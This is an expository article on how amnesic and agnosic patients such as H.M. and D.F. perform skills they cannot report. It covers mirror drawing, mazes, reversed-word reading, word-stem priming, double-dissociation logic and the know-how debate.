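# Performing a skill without being able to report it in amnesia and visual form agnosia

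## Testing knowledge by action and by report

People can do many things that they cannot describe, such as typing. Psychologists at Vanderbilt University in the United States and Kobe University in Japan gave 100 people a short typing test, then 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), they averaged 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy, but put only about 15 letters in the right place. To test whether typists memorise the layout as beginners and later forget it, the psychologists had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once reasonably proficient, these typists could place 17 letters on average, about as many as people managed for the ordinary keyboard, so they had apparently learned to type on the Dvorak keyboard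 without ever memorising where the keys were.

How much typists can report also depends on how the question is asked. In *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) tested typists' knowledge of the keyboard with free recall, cued recall and recognition, and found it incomplete and inaccurate. Asking for one key at a time raised their accuracy from 57 to 79 percent. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the direction from one letter to another. Those who only imagined the keyboard made larger errors than those who typed the two letters first.

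Brain damage can make the gap between doing and reporting much wider. The standard cases are the patients H.M. and D.F. H.M., who became amnesic after brain surgery, learned to draw in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. D.F., whose brain was deprived of oxygen during carbon monoxide poisoning, can post a card through a slot whose angle she cannot report. Such cases led to the influential theories that the brain has several memory systems and that it has one visual pathway for perceiving things and another for acting on them. Both theories have critics, and much of the argument is about what the tests can show.

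### Amnesia, agnosia and two kinds of test

Anterograde amnesia is the loss of the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after a brain injury. H.M. developed it after a surgeon removed tissue from the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, on both sides of his brain. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, recounts that H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened, with no apparent loss of general intelligence or perception. Many researchers of the time thought that memory was spread widely over the cortex and bound up with perception and intellect, but H.M.'s case suggested that memory could be impaired separately.

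H.M. lost declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall and state. Procedural memory is memory that shows as improved performance of a skill, whether or not the person recalls learning it. Squire defines it more narrowly, as skill-based knowledge that grows gradually "with little ability to report what is being learned". This narrower definition fixes in advance how much people can report, which experiments should determine. Priming is another kind of memory, in which an earlier encounter with an item changes how a person responds to it, even if they don't recall the encounter.

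People with visual form agnosia cannot perceive shape, size or orientation by sight, although their acuity and colour vision are largely intact. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes D.F., a patient with the condition who cannot tell a rectangular block of wood from a square one with the same surface area but still sees colours and visual textures relatively well.

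Researchers use two kinds of test to find what such patients retain. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, define them by their instructions. In a direct test, the instructions refer to a past event, such as when a person is asked which words were on a list they read earlier. In an indirect test, the instructions mention only the current task, such as naming a briefly flashed word or filling in its missing letters, and the experimenter looks for a change caused by the earlier event. This always requires a comparison, such as whether the person names previously seen words better than new ones, because someone who names a flashed word correctly may simply be good at the task. The same terms can also be applied to vision. Asking D.F. for the angle of the slot is a direct test of what she sees, and handing her a card to post through it is an indirect test.

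### From damage to function

Neuropsychologists use the pattern of failures and successes in people with brain damage to infer what the separate parts of a normal mind might be. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, sets out the assumptions behind this inference: that the mind consists of somewhat independent components; that damage can weaken or delete a component but cannot add a new one or massively reorganise the rest; and that all healthy people share the same basic arrangement, so one patient can be informative about everybody. Even under these assumptions, a patient may relearn a task by using intact components in a new way, so a normal score does not necessarily mean that the usual component survived. That possibility deserves some weight with patients such as H.M. and D.F., whom researchers have tested for decades.

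A dissociation is impaired performance on one task together with normal or much better performance on another. On its own, it is weak evidence for separate components, because the failed task may just be harder. Davies borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. A single weakened reading system would produce this result, so it doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

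In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy. He was considering damage to the temporal lobes that impairs telling things apart by sight but not by touch. The temporal lobes might serve both abilities, with sight being more vulnerable to damage. To rule this out, Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch, which should not happen if sight were simply the harder task. Two patients or groups with opposite patterns of impaired and intact tasks form a double dissociation.

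In the 1960s most psychologists believed that new information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. H.M. was consistent with this view, since he could repeat a short string of digits but not retain new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a man with a head injury who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. Shallice says he told her that this was theoretically impossible. They later published the case together, and it moved opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

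Differences in task difficulty can still confound the comparison. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who have lost different amounts of the same resource, such as attention. On Task X, performance falls steadily as more of the resource is lost. On Task Y, it holds up until about 30 percent is gone and later drops steeply.

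| Resource lost | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 75 percent of normal | about normal |
| 70 percent | 30 percent of normal | below 30 percent of normal |

The two patients differ only in how severely they are affected. The mildly affected patient does better on Task Y than on Task X, and the severely affected patient shows the reverse, so their results look like a double dissociation.

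Shallice's safeguard is to compare the patients with each other on each task, as well as comparing each patient's two scores. If losing more of a resource never improves performance on either task, a patient P who beats patient Q on Task X must have more of the resource left, and so must do at least as well as Q on Task Y. If Q beats P on Task Y, one shared resource cannot explain the results. It could still explain the results of the imaginary patients in the table, because the mildly affected one does better on both tasks.

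Even when two patients show a double dissociation, there can be other explanations than separate systems. Davies describes a system with two components that both serve both tasks. If each task relies more on a different component, partial damage to one component in one patient and to the other in the second can produce a double dissociation. Shallice gives an example without separate components. One person has a blind patch 9 degrees from the centre of gaze, and another has one at 15 degrees. Each sees where the other does not, but 9 and 15 degrees are places in one continuous visual field, with no separate system for each. Davies therefore treats double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence rather than the "conclusive proof" Teuber called it. It supports whichever theory explains it best, and a theory can lose that support when somebody thinks of a better explanation. This seems right,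 and it means that the strength of the evidence depends on how seriously people have looked for rival explanations.

Neuropsychologists also classify dissociations by how well the patient does on the better task. Performance on that task is normal in a classical dissociation, whereas in a strong dissociation the patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one. Whitwell and colleagues acknowledge that D.F.'s dissociation is strong, since her actions are slightly worse than those of healthy people and her judgements of shape are far worse. The gap is real in either case, but a strong dissociation also requires an explanation of the milder deficit.

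In studies of single patients, two people can also seem to have opposite problems by chance if a test gives different scores from one day to the next. And if the only criterion were a cutoff between normal and impaired, a patient whose two scores fell just either side of it would count as having a classical dissociation. *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies* reports computer simulations in which as many as 55.1 percent of patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks were wrongly classified as having some kind of dissociation. Statisticians therefore also ask for a significant difference between the patient's two scores, measured against the differences found in healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes that a significant difference of this kind is the only criterion logically needed.

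### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person shows of that ability on one occasion and under one set of conditions. This distinction applies to all of these tests. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply it to both people and AI, and conclude that passing one test does not establish an ability, nor does failing one prove that it is absent. They give the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that somebody else can be mistaken about where an object is. A child who understands this may still fail because the wording of the question confuses her.

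A patient who cannot state the angle of a slot may lack the information altogether, or may have it in a form that can guide the hand but cannot be put into words. A patient may also succeed at a task in a way the experimenter did not intend, such as by feeling for the edge of an object instead of seeing it. Experimenters usually distinguish between these possibilities by changing the conditions one at a time and checking whether performance changes.

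### Unreported, unconscious and separate

Discussions of amnesia and agnosia often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a person cannot report some knowledge, that the person is not conscious of it, and that a separate brain system holds it.

An experimenter can observe that a person fails to report something, but has to infer whether the person was conscious of it, and the kind of test does not settle the question. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork complained that psychologists were using the term "implicit memory" both for indirect tests and for memory without conscious recollection. Using one term for both hides the cases in which a memory comes to mind without anyone asking for it or the person trying to retrieve it.

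Such cases are common. Richardson-Klavehn, Lee and colleagues (1994), in *Intention and awareness in perceptual identification priming*, presented students with 90 words. The students heard half of the words and judged how recently they had come across the thing named, and they saw the other half and counted the enclosed spaces in the letters. On a later recognition test, which is direct, they did better with the words they had heard. On an indirect test, in which they identified words from a brief glimpse, the words they had seen gave the bigger advantage. A questionnaire showed that awareness of the old words was ubiquitous among the students who took the indirect test. When the psychologists told another group to use their memory of the earlier words to help them, the crossed pattern vanished. The two tests differed in whether people were trying to remember, so the crossed result does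 not necessarily reflect a difference between conscious and unconscious memory.

The students had healthy memories. Richardson-Klavehn and colleagues accept that priming can be normal in amnesic patients who score at the very bottom on direct tests. The case for an unconscious influence is much stronger in these patients, but it depends on their failure to recollect as well as on the indirect test.

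A lack of awareness also does not by itself show that a separate brain system is at work. Typists with undamaged brains, for example, cannot say where the keys are. Evidence for separate systems has to come from the pattern of impaired and intact abilities across patients, and knowing where each patient's damage lies can strengthen it. On the traditional view, the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, serves conscious long-term memory, and other regions serve the unconscious kinds. Over the past two decades, however, some brain-imaging studies have reported hippocampal activity during indirect tests. Steinkrauss and Slotnick (2024), in *Is implicit memory associated with the hippocampus?*, examined whether any of those studies had convincingly excluded conscious memory as the source of the activity. If one had, a memory could be unconscious and still involve a structure that was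 damaged in H.M.

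## H.M. learns to draw in a mirror

### The operation

A bicycle knocked H.M. down when he was seven, and he had epileptic seizures from the age of ten. By 1953, when he was 27, the seizures had become so frequent that he could no longer work. In *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported more than 50 generalised convulsions a year and many minor attacks every day, despite nearly toxic doses of medication. William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, offered him an experimental operation he had already performed on psychotic patients. H.M. and his family agreed.

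Scoville reported removing the hippocampus, the amygdala (a structure involved in emotion) and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus on each side. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that he had removed less than he thought. According to Squire, the gap extended a little over 5 centimetres back from the tip of the temporal lobe, instead of the 8 Scoville had estimated, and the rear of the parahippocampal gyrus was largely intact. People with damage to the hippocampus alone have considerably milder amnesia than H.M. did, so some of his memory loss must have come from damage to the surrounding tissue.

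The operation controlled H.M.'s epilepsy, and he had a generalised convulsion only once every two or three years, but it also left him amnesic. Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, had already studied two patients with a similar, less severe amnesia after surgery on one temporal lobe. When Scoville heard about them, he told their surgeon about H.M., and Milner travelled to Hartford to examine him. Scoville and Milner published the first results in *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957).

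H.M.'s IQ was 104 shortly before the operation, 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962. The rise may only mean that fewer seizures interrupted him, since before the operation he had as many as 12 minor attacks in one two-hour testing session. His memory quotient in 1962 was 64 on a standard scale where the average is about 100. He could repeat six digits forwards, and he could keep a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously. Once distracted, he forgot both the number and that he had been given one. In hospital in 1966, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask, with many apologies, where he was and how he had come to be there.

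### Tracing the star

In the mirror-drawing experiment, which Milner published in 1962, H.M. had to draw a pencil line all the way round a five-pointed star, staying in the narrow space between its two outlines. He could see the star, the pencil and his own hand only in a mirror. The reflection reverses some directions, so a movement that looks right takes the pencil the wrong way, and people have to learn a new relation between what they see and how they move.

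Milner recorded how long H.M. took and how many errors he made, and both fell over his first session of about ten attempts. On each of the next two days, he kept his earlier gains and improved further. At the end of the third day, he did not remember having done the task before, and it did not even feel familiar.

H.M.'s falling error count is an indirect test of memory, while asking him whether he had done the task before is a direct one. The overnight gaps matter most because, although he could hold on to a number by rehearsing it, he could not have rehearsed a way of moving his hand through an evening of other activities and a night's sleep. Something lasting must therefore have formed in his brain, outside the tissue that Scoville had removed.

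Milner's experiment showed that H.M. could learn the skill, but because she reported no control data, it didn't show whether he learned it as well as a healthy person would have. Writers on the case often confuse the two. Corkin (2013), in *The Nature of Amnesia*, describes his learning of motor skills as intact, but the star-tracing results alone don't show that.

Suzanne Corkin, who had been Milner's student, supplied the missing comparison in 1968, when she tested H.M. and healthy volunteers on several other motor tasks. H.M. started below the volunteers and performed worse overall, but he improved steadily over several consecutive days. This is a strong dissociation rather than a classical one, as the previous section defines them, so his weaker motor performance needs its own explanation. The most likely cause is damage to his cerebellum, which helps to control movement, rather than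 his memory loss. Years of taking phenytoin for epilepsy had shrunk his cerebellum, and he was slow at most things he did with his hands. Other amnesic patients do not usually have this damage, so studying them is a better way to find out whether amnesia itself slows the learning of a skill.

In 1993, John Gabrieli, Corkin and two colleagues reported that H.M. had fully retained his mirror-tracing skill after nearly a year.

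For some time, psychologists thought motor skills were the only new things amnesic patients could learn. They gave up that view as they found that these patients could learn other things too. H.M., for example, showed normal priming on many tests.

### Faster through the maze, with as many errors

H.M. learned to trace the star, but he could not learn every task that he did with his hands. In an experiment that Corkin published in 1965, H.M. put his hand under a black curtain and pushed a stylus through a maze that he could not see. The route had ten points at which he had to choose a direction, and a bell rang whenever he took a wrong turn. He made ten attempts a day for eight days. Healthy volunteers mastered the maze in about 30 attempts. After 80 attempts, H.M. was still making as many errors as he had at the start, although he got through the maze faster and faster.

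H.M. got faster at the maze but made no fewer errors, so his errors alone would have suggested that he had learned nothing, and his times alone that the maze was another spared skill. The two measures reflect different parts of the task. Moving a stylus smoothly along a groove takes much the same kind of practice as tracing the star. Avoiding wrong turns requires remembering a sequence of ten turns, which is more than H.M. could hold in mind at once. Tracing the star doesn't require this because its outline is always in view.

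To test whether the length of the route was the obstacle, Milner and colleagues blocked the maze halfway in 1966, which left five choices. H.M.'s errors decreased on almost every one of ten days, but in 300 attempts he never managed three perfect runs in a row. Shortening a visual maze also helped. He had made no progress on the full version, with 28 choices, in 215 attempts, whereas comparable people learn it in fewer than 25. When the experimenters covered most of the board, leaving only a very short path, he reached three perfect runs after 155 attempts, and after a six-day break he still did much better than a beginner. Practice on this path did not help him at all with a slightly longer one that began at the same point.

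H.M. could learn a route if it was short enough, but he learned it extremely slowly, and what he learned did not help him with anything else. He also failed at some tasks that researchers had expected amnesic patients to learn as habits or skills, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and choosing the correct object in each of several pairs.

### Sorting cards by a rule he could not recall

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards that can be grouped by the colour, form or number of the figures on them. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. After ten correct choices in a row, the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning, and the person has to notice the change and find the new rule.

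H.M. took the test in 1955 and again in 1962, by which time he had forgotten the first occasion. In 1962 he found each of the three rules twice within 84 cards, a superior performance. Afterwards he assumed that he had sorted by the same principle throughout.

As with the star, H.M. performed well at card sorting but could not report it, though the explanation is probably different. Card sorting does not require lasting memory. H.M. only needed to keep the current rule in mind, and using it on every card amounted to constant rehearsal. Milner and colleagues think his amnesia even helped, because he quickly forgot a rule once it had stopped working, whereas many people with frontal-lobe damage go on applying the old one. Afterwards he could not remember the previous few minutes, and he filled the gap with a plausible guess. He did the same when somebody asked who had packed his suitcase for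 a journey to Boston. His father had packed it because his mother was in hospital, but the next day H.M. answered that it must have been his mother, since she always did these things.

The card test also yields a double dissociation. K.M., whose surgeon had removed the front of both frontal lobes, kept sorting by rules that no longer applied, but he made only one mistake when he had to pick out 12 photographed faces from 25 after a 90-second delay. H.M. sorted the cards better than K.M. but was badly impaired with the faces, so the loss of a single shared resource cannot account for both results.

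### Looms, joysticks and watering cans

H.M. was one man with an unusual operation and a shrunken cerebellum, and tracing a star in a mirror is not much like any everyday task. A larger study helps with the first problem. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, which involves keeping a stylus touching a small metal disc on a revolving turntable. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe and 13 to the basal forebrain, which is further forward. All 28 patients learned the task normally.

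Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia*, addressed the second problem with five tasks modelled on real work. Ten amnesic patients and 25 healthy people wove fabric on a loom, traced shapes that moved across a screen as if on a conveyor belt, and used a joystick that worked in reverse to line up a cursor with a target. They also poured water from a height into narrow cylinders and learned to press five hidden buttons in a fixed order. Nine of the patients had become amnesic after encephalitis or a loss of oxygen, and one after a stroke in the thalamus.

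Both groups improved at every task in the first session. The table compares their later performance with their first attempt.

| Task | Better than first attempt after 24 hours | Better than first attempt after about two months |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving | both groups | both groups |
| Tracing moving shapes | both groups | patients only |
| Reversed joystick | borderline in both groups | healthy group only |
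| Pouring water | healthy group only | neither group |
| Hidden buttons | neither group | neither group |

The patients remembered little about the tasks. A day after the first session, they answered 15 percent of open questions about the tasks correctly, against 79 percent for the healthy group, and three patients recalled nothing. When asked whether they had done each of 40 described activities, they were right 79 percent of the time. Answering no every time would have scored 85 percent, because 34 of the 40 descriptions were false.

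The evidence that amnesic patients can learn practical skills within a session is therefore good, but it is less certain that they keep them as well as other people. Cavaco and colleagues found few significant differences between the groups, but with at most ten patients, and 10 to 16 healthy people with complete two-month results on each task, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. On the joystick task, the healthy group did retain more after two months, once the analysis adjusted for each person's starting performance. The order of the tasks may also have affected retention. Everyone learned the hidden buttons first and the loom last, and learning a second motor skill within a few hours can disrupt the first. That would explain why even healthy people lost the button sequence.

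The patients improved more than the healthy group on the loom, but they had started much more slowly, and the advantage disappeared when the analysis took this into account. The patients with the most extensive damage tended to improve most. Cavaco and colleagues suggested that declarative memory might interfere with learning a skill, but a slow start explains the result just as well.

### Does a skill depend on knowing facts?

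An experimenter told patients what to do with the loom or the joystick before they touched it, and somebody also had to explain the star-drawing task to H.M. Some philosophers think that this need for instructions undermines the usual reading of his case.

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so a person who knows how to swim knows certain facts about swimming. Amnesia looks like an obvious counterexample, and *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses it as one. If H.M. knew how to trace the star but had retained no facts about doing it, the two kinds of knowledge must be different.

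In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), Stanley, a philosopher, and John Krakauer, a neurologist who studies movement, deny that H.M. had acquired a skill at all. They argue that a skilled person can start the activity at will and so must know what to do to start it. An archer, for example, knows that she can begin to shoot by fitting an arrow to the bow. At every session, the experimenter told H.M. how to start, so he had this knowledge while he drew, even though he later forgot it.

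Stanley and Krakauer find support in an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could work out by looking at them. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only because someone explained every day what the tools were and how to use them. Stanley and Krakauer point out that a tennis player who needed to be told before each match what a racket is would not count as skilled. In their view, H.M. and these patients improved only in "motor acuity": their movements became smoother and less variable, much as people can learn to see finer differences with practice.

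There is independent evidence that the body can adjust to a new situation separately from the person's knowledge of what to do. Krakauer and a colleague had healthy people move a cursor to targets without seeing their hand, while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. They told people about the rotation and had them cancel it by aiming 45 degrees to the other side. This worked at once, but people became steadily less accurate as they continued, because some part of the motor system was also adapting to the rotation and pushing the cursor past the target. The participants found this frustrating and had no idea that they were adapting. It is hard to call an adjustment a skill when it defeats the person's own purpose, and Stanley and Krakauer use the result to argue that H.M.'s improvement with the mirror was the same kind of adjustment.

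The best evidence against their account of H.M. comes from a paper that Krakauer himself wrote with Reza Shadmehr six years earlier, *Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (2007). It describes an experiment from 1997, when H.M. was 71. He used the handle of a robotic arm to steer a cursor to targets, which exploded when he reached them in time. After a few minutes, the robot began to push his hand off course. He learned to push back, and when the experimenters switched the force off without warning, he missed in the opposite direction, which showed that he had come to expect the force.

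When H.M. first sat in front of the machine, he waited for instructions, as newcomers do. He went to lunch, and when he returned four hours later he said he had never seen the machine. The experimenters pushed its arm aside and asked him to sit down. He reached for the handle, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen for the cursor. His first movements compensated for a force the machine was no longer applying. The next day he again began without being told what to do.

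This contradicts Stanley and Krakauer's claim that amnesic patients could do none of these tasks without fresh instruction each day. They do not cite the robot experiment. They could still say that H.M. knew what to do with the handle, because they do not think a person has to be able to put knowledge into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who can explain how to fight a left-hander only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". But that would mean H.M. had retained knowledge of how to begin, so they would have to accept that he could acquire a skill after all.

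H.M. had retained instructions before. In the experiment with the shortened tactile maze, the examiner began each session by asking him what the stylus, a ballpoint pen, was for. After 80 attempts he still said it was for writing. Ten attempts later he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes. On another occasion, an examiner who wanted to test his sense of touch asked him to hold out his hands. He also closed his eyes, as others had told him to do earlier that day. In old age he learned to use a walker, and *A life without memories* (Shadmehr, 2013) reports that he would use it without a reminder.

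The robot observation is limited evidence because it comes from one man on two return visits, and nobody had planned it as a test of whether he would start unprompted. The exploding targets reminded H.M. of hunting birds as a boy, a story he repeatedly told with delight, and Krakauer and Shadmehr suspect that he might have been less eager if the machine had simply displayed a score. Roy and Park's tools offered no such pleasure, which may be why their patients needed prompting every day.

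Stanley and Krakauer are right that in most experiments on amnesia, researchers supply the instructions when they measure a skill, and that this makes the patients look more independent than they are. They also expect healthy people to outperform patients after long practice, because healthy people can remember which posture or grip worked and build on it. The short sessions that Cavaco and colleagues used could not have shown this. The larger claim, that H.M. had no skill, depends mostly on how much one's definition of skill requires. *Knowledge and skill*, a commentary from the University of Groningen, argues that Stanley and Krakauer seem to contradict themselves, because they have to treat knowledge and skill as separate things before they can show that skill depends on knowledge. Krakauer has since said, in an interview in Kim (2021), *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, that he would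 rather divide behaviour into components than argue over blanket terms. That seems better. H.M. learned to move accurately in the mirror and, with the robot, to begin without help, and researchers can test these abilities separately however they define skill.

Facts and skills can also survive together. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a patient named Johnson, once an artist, musician and amateur pilot, who has lost much of what she knew about these fields but still remembers the facts relevant to doing them. She learned these facts before her illness, so her case cannot show what a person with amnesia can newly learn. But it does suggest that a memory's usefulness for action may affect whether it survives, even if it is a memory of a fact.

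### The floor plan

H.M. learned some facts after the operation and could report them. In 1958, five years after the operation, he moved with his parents to a small bungalow. In 1966 he drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow from memory. He moved out in 1974, but three years later he still gave the bungalow as his address and drew the plan again with every room in the right place. He also recognised President Kennedy's head on a coin and said that Kennedy had been assassinated, though he could not say how it happened or who succeeded him.

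These memories weaken the simple summary that H.M. kept the ability to do things and lost the ability to report them. His declarative memory was very poor, but he still had some. He had walked through the bungalow every day for years, which gave him far more practice than any maze experiment did. The surviving rear part of his parahippocampal gyrus, which receives spatial information, may also have helped. He knew the district only within two or three blocks of the house. When Milner and colleagues drove him home from Boston in 1966 and asked for directions, he confidently guided them to the street where he had lived before the operation.

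Long exposure did not always have this effect. After his father died in 1967, H.M. spent his weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. Six months later he could not describe the place, the work or the route he travelled there every day.

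## Amnesic patients read reversed words and complete word stems

How many words an amnesic patient seems to remember from a list depends on how they are tested. In *Amnesic syndrome*, Warrington and Weiskrantz (1970) had patients study words and then tested their memory. The patients did badly when they had to recall the words unaided or recognise them among others, but they did well when they were shown fragments of the words, such as the first few letters. The question in the paper's full title is whether amnesia is a failure of "consolidation or retrieval", that is, of storing new memories or of getting at them later. The fragments could not have helped patients who had stored nothing, so some trace of the words must have survived.

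Warrington and Weiskrantz also showed incomplete drawings to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a lasting memory disorder that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in alcoholics. The syndrome damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deep in the brain. H.M.'s surgeon, in contrast, had removed tissue from the medial temporal lobe. The patients learned to recognise the drawings but did not remember doing the task before. Schacter and colleagues (1993) write that psychologists turned their attention to memory without recollection only after a series of striking findings.

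A fragment is an ambiguous test, though, because it may remind the patient of the list or may just be a puzzle that the patient can solve without remembering anything. Practice might also make people better at solving fragments in general, even if they remember nothing about the particular words.

### Reading words in a mirror

In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire published an experiment that separated learning a skill from learning particular words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes it. The amnesic patients were four people with Korsakoff's syndrome, three who had become amnesic after electroconvulsive therapy and one with another brain injury. They and six healthy people read aloud the three mirror-reversed nouns on each card and pressed a button when they finished. They read five blocks of ten cards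 on each of three consecutive days, and one more block 13 weeks later. Half of the cards were repeated throughout the experiment, and the others were always new.

Faster reading of the new cards can only come from a general skill at reading reversed print, and any further gain on the repeated cards must come from some memory of those words. Everyone got faster on both kinds of card, but more so on the repeated ones. The patients improved on the new cards at the same rate as the healthy people and had kept the skill just as well 13 weeks later. But they gained less from repetition than the healthy people did, and they were poor at recognising the words they had read.

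The patients did benefit from the repeated words, possibly through priming, which needs no recollection. A healthy reader can also remember that one card says, for example, "giraffe" and skip most of the work of deciphering it.

Reversed print is hard to read at first, and most of the improvement comes early. In *Intact Acquisition and Short-Term Retention of Non-Motor Procedural Learning in Parkinson's Disease* (2016), healthy older adults in the comparison group took about 23 seconds to read the first new sets of three words, 14 seconds by the fourth block and 13 by the tenth.

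The eight patients were a small group with three different kinds of amnesia, but a later experiment produced the same result and also found the opposite pattern in Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to control movement. In 1984 Maryann Martone and colleagues tested mirror reading in eight patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, ten with Huntington's disease and ten healthy people. The Korsakoff patients learned the skill at a normal rate but did not recognise the words, whereas the Huntington's patients recognised the words but did not learn the skill normally. This is a double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's test because each group did better than the other on one of the two measures.

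It is less clear which part of the brain supports the skill. Parkinson's disease also disrupts the striatum, by depriving it of dopamine, yet the Parkinson's patients in the 2016 study learned to read reversed words. On medication, their time fell from 22 seconds in the first block to 13 in the last. The evidence on Korsakoff patients is also mixed. Oudman and colleagues conclude from the mirror-reading experiments as a whole that such patients need additional sessions to learn the skill, although they report that Cohen and Squire's patients and Martone's learned at a normal rate.

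Some patients can learn a mental procedure in the same way. Neil Charness and colleagues taught one man with Korsakoff's syndrome and seven healthy people a method for squaring two-digit numbers, over seven sessions on separate days. The man came to use the method as fast as the others did, but he could not describe it when asked. He also could not deal with exceptions to it, so what he had learned was less flexible than what the healthy people had learned. Charness and colleagues suggest that each step had come to trigger the next, which would let him run through the procedure without being able to inspect or adapt it.

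People seem to learn something narrower from practice with fragmented pictures than from practice with a mirror. When Rosemary Fama and colleagues gave four Korsakoff patients two sets of incomplete pictures, the patients got better at identifying the pictures they had seen, but this did not help them with another, equally difficult set. To find out what kind of memory underlies this learning about particular pictures, an experimenter has to keep the items the same and change what people try to do with them.

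### The same stems with two instructions

In 1984, Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler had amnesic patients and control participants study a list of words and then gave them three-letter stems. Schacter (1986) gives the example of CHA- for CHAIR. In one test, people completed each stem with the first word that came to mind, and in the other, they used the stem to help them remember a word from the list. McAndrews and colleagues point out that the letters were the same in both tests and only the instruction differed.

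The patients produced as many of the studied words as the controls did when told to say the first word that came to mind, but fewer when told to remember the studied words. They were also impaired at recalling the words without any letters and at recognising them. The effect of the list on stem completion faded at a similar rate in both groups and was gone after about two hours.

The difference probably arises because trying to remember helps only people who can recollect the list. A healthy person who sees CHA- can think back to the list, reject "chapter" because it was not there, and keep trying until they think of "chair". An amnesic patient remembers little of the list and so gives whatever word comes to mind. If so, the patients do worse than the controls under the second instruction mainly because the controls can then use recollection, which they had no reason to use under the first.

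This also suggests why Warrington and Weiskrantz's patients did so well. They may have treated the letters as a guessing game, whatever they thought the experimenter wanted. Somebody who remembers nothing can still guess a word that completes a stem, and is more likely to guess one they saw recently.

Because people sometimes complete a stem with the right word by chance, psychologists subtract a baseline. Suppose a woman studies 20 words and later completes 40 stems, 20 from the studied words and 20 from words she did not study. She completes 9 of the 20 studied stems with the studied word, or 45 percent, and 2 of the other 20 with the word the experimenter had in mind, or 10 percent. Her priming score is 45 minus 10, or 35 percentage points. A control with a baseline of 20 percent would have to complete 55 percent of the studied stems to get the same score.

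The baseline is fair only if the studied and unstudied words are equally easy to produce. An experiment on 84 psychology students in *Probing potential priming* (2022) therefore used two lists of 24 words. Half of the students studied one list and half the other, so each word was a studied word for some students and a baseline word for the rest. The priming effect is usually moderate. Soler, Dasí and Ruiz (2015), in *Priming in word stem completion tasks*, found an average priming score of 22 percentage points among 305 people.

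In *Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia* (2015), amnesic patients tried to remember a studied word that completed each stem and, if they could not, said the first word that came to mind. A correct answer could therefore reflect either deliberate recall or priming. The experimenters had included this test partly so that even the most severely amnesic people would have some success. Shortly after studying a list, the patients completed between 56 and 63 percent of the stems correctly, but the experimenters did not analyse the scores further because the patients and the controls might have relied on priming to different degrees.

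Researchers who want to measure recollection must instead keep priming from influencing the results. *A Functional MRI Paradigm Suitable for Language and Memory Mapping* (2020) describes a test for children with epilepsy in which every stem fits at least four other common words. One-third of the stems match none of the words the child has heard, and the correct response to these is "pass". The score is the percentage of words correctly recalled minus the false alarms, so completing every stem with whatever comes to mind lowers the child's score.

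### Words that H.M. never learned

H.M. also completed stems normally, as long as he had known the words before his operation in 1953. Postle and Corkin (1998), in *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words*, tested him with these older words and with words that came into common use after 1965, when he had been amnesic for at least 12 years. He read words such as "fractal" aloud from a screen, and a minute later he completed three-letter stems with the first word that came to mind. His priming was normal for the older words, but his score for the newer ones did not differ from zero.

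Postle and Corkin had predicted this. They proposed that reading a familiar word makes its entry in a person's mental vocabulary easier to find for a while, so the person is more likely to complete a matching stem with that word. H.M. could pronounce "fractal" from its spelling, but he had no entry for it, so reading it would not make him more likely to complete FRA- with it. He would instead use a word he had known as a young man, such as "fraction".

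The same experiment included P.N., who had become amnesic only recently and so had years to learn the newer words with a healthy memory. P.N. showed more priming than H.M. with these words. H.M. therefore failed because he had been amnesic when everybody else was learning the words, not because he was amnesic at the time of the test.

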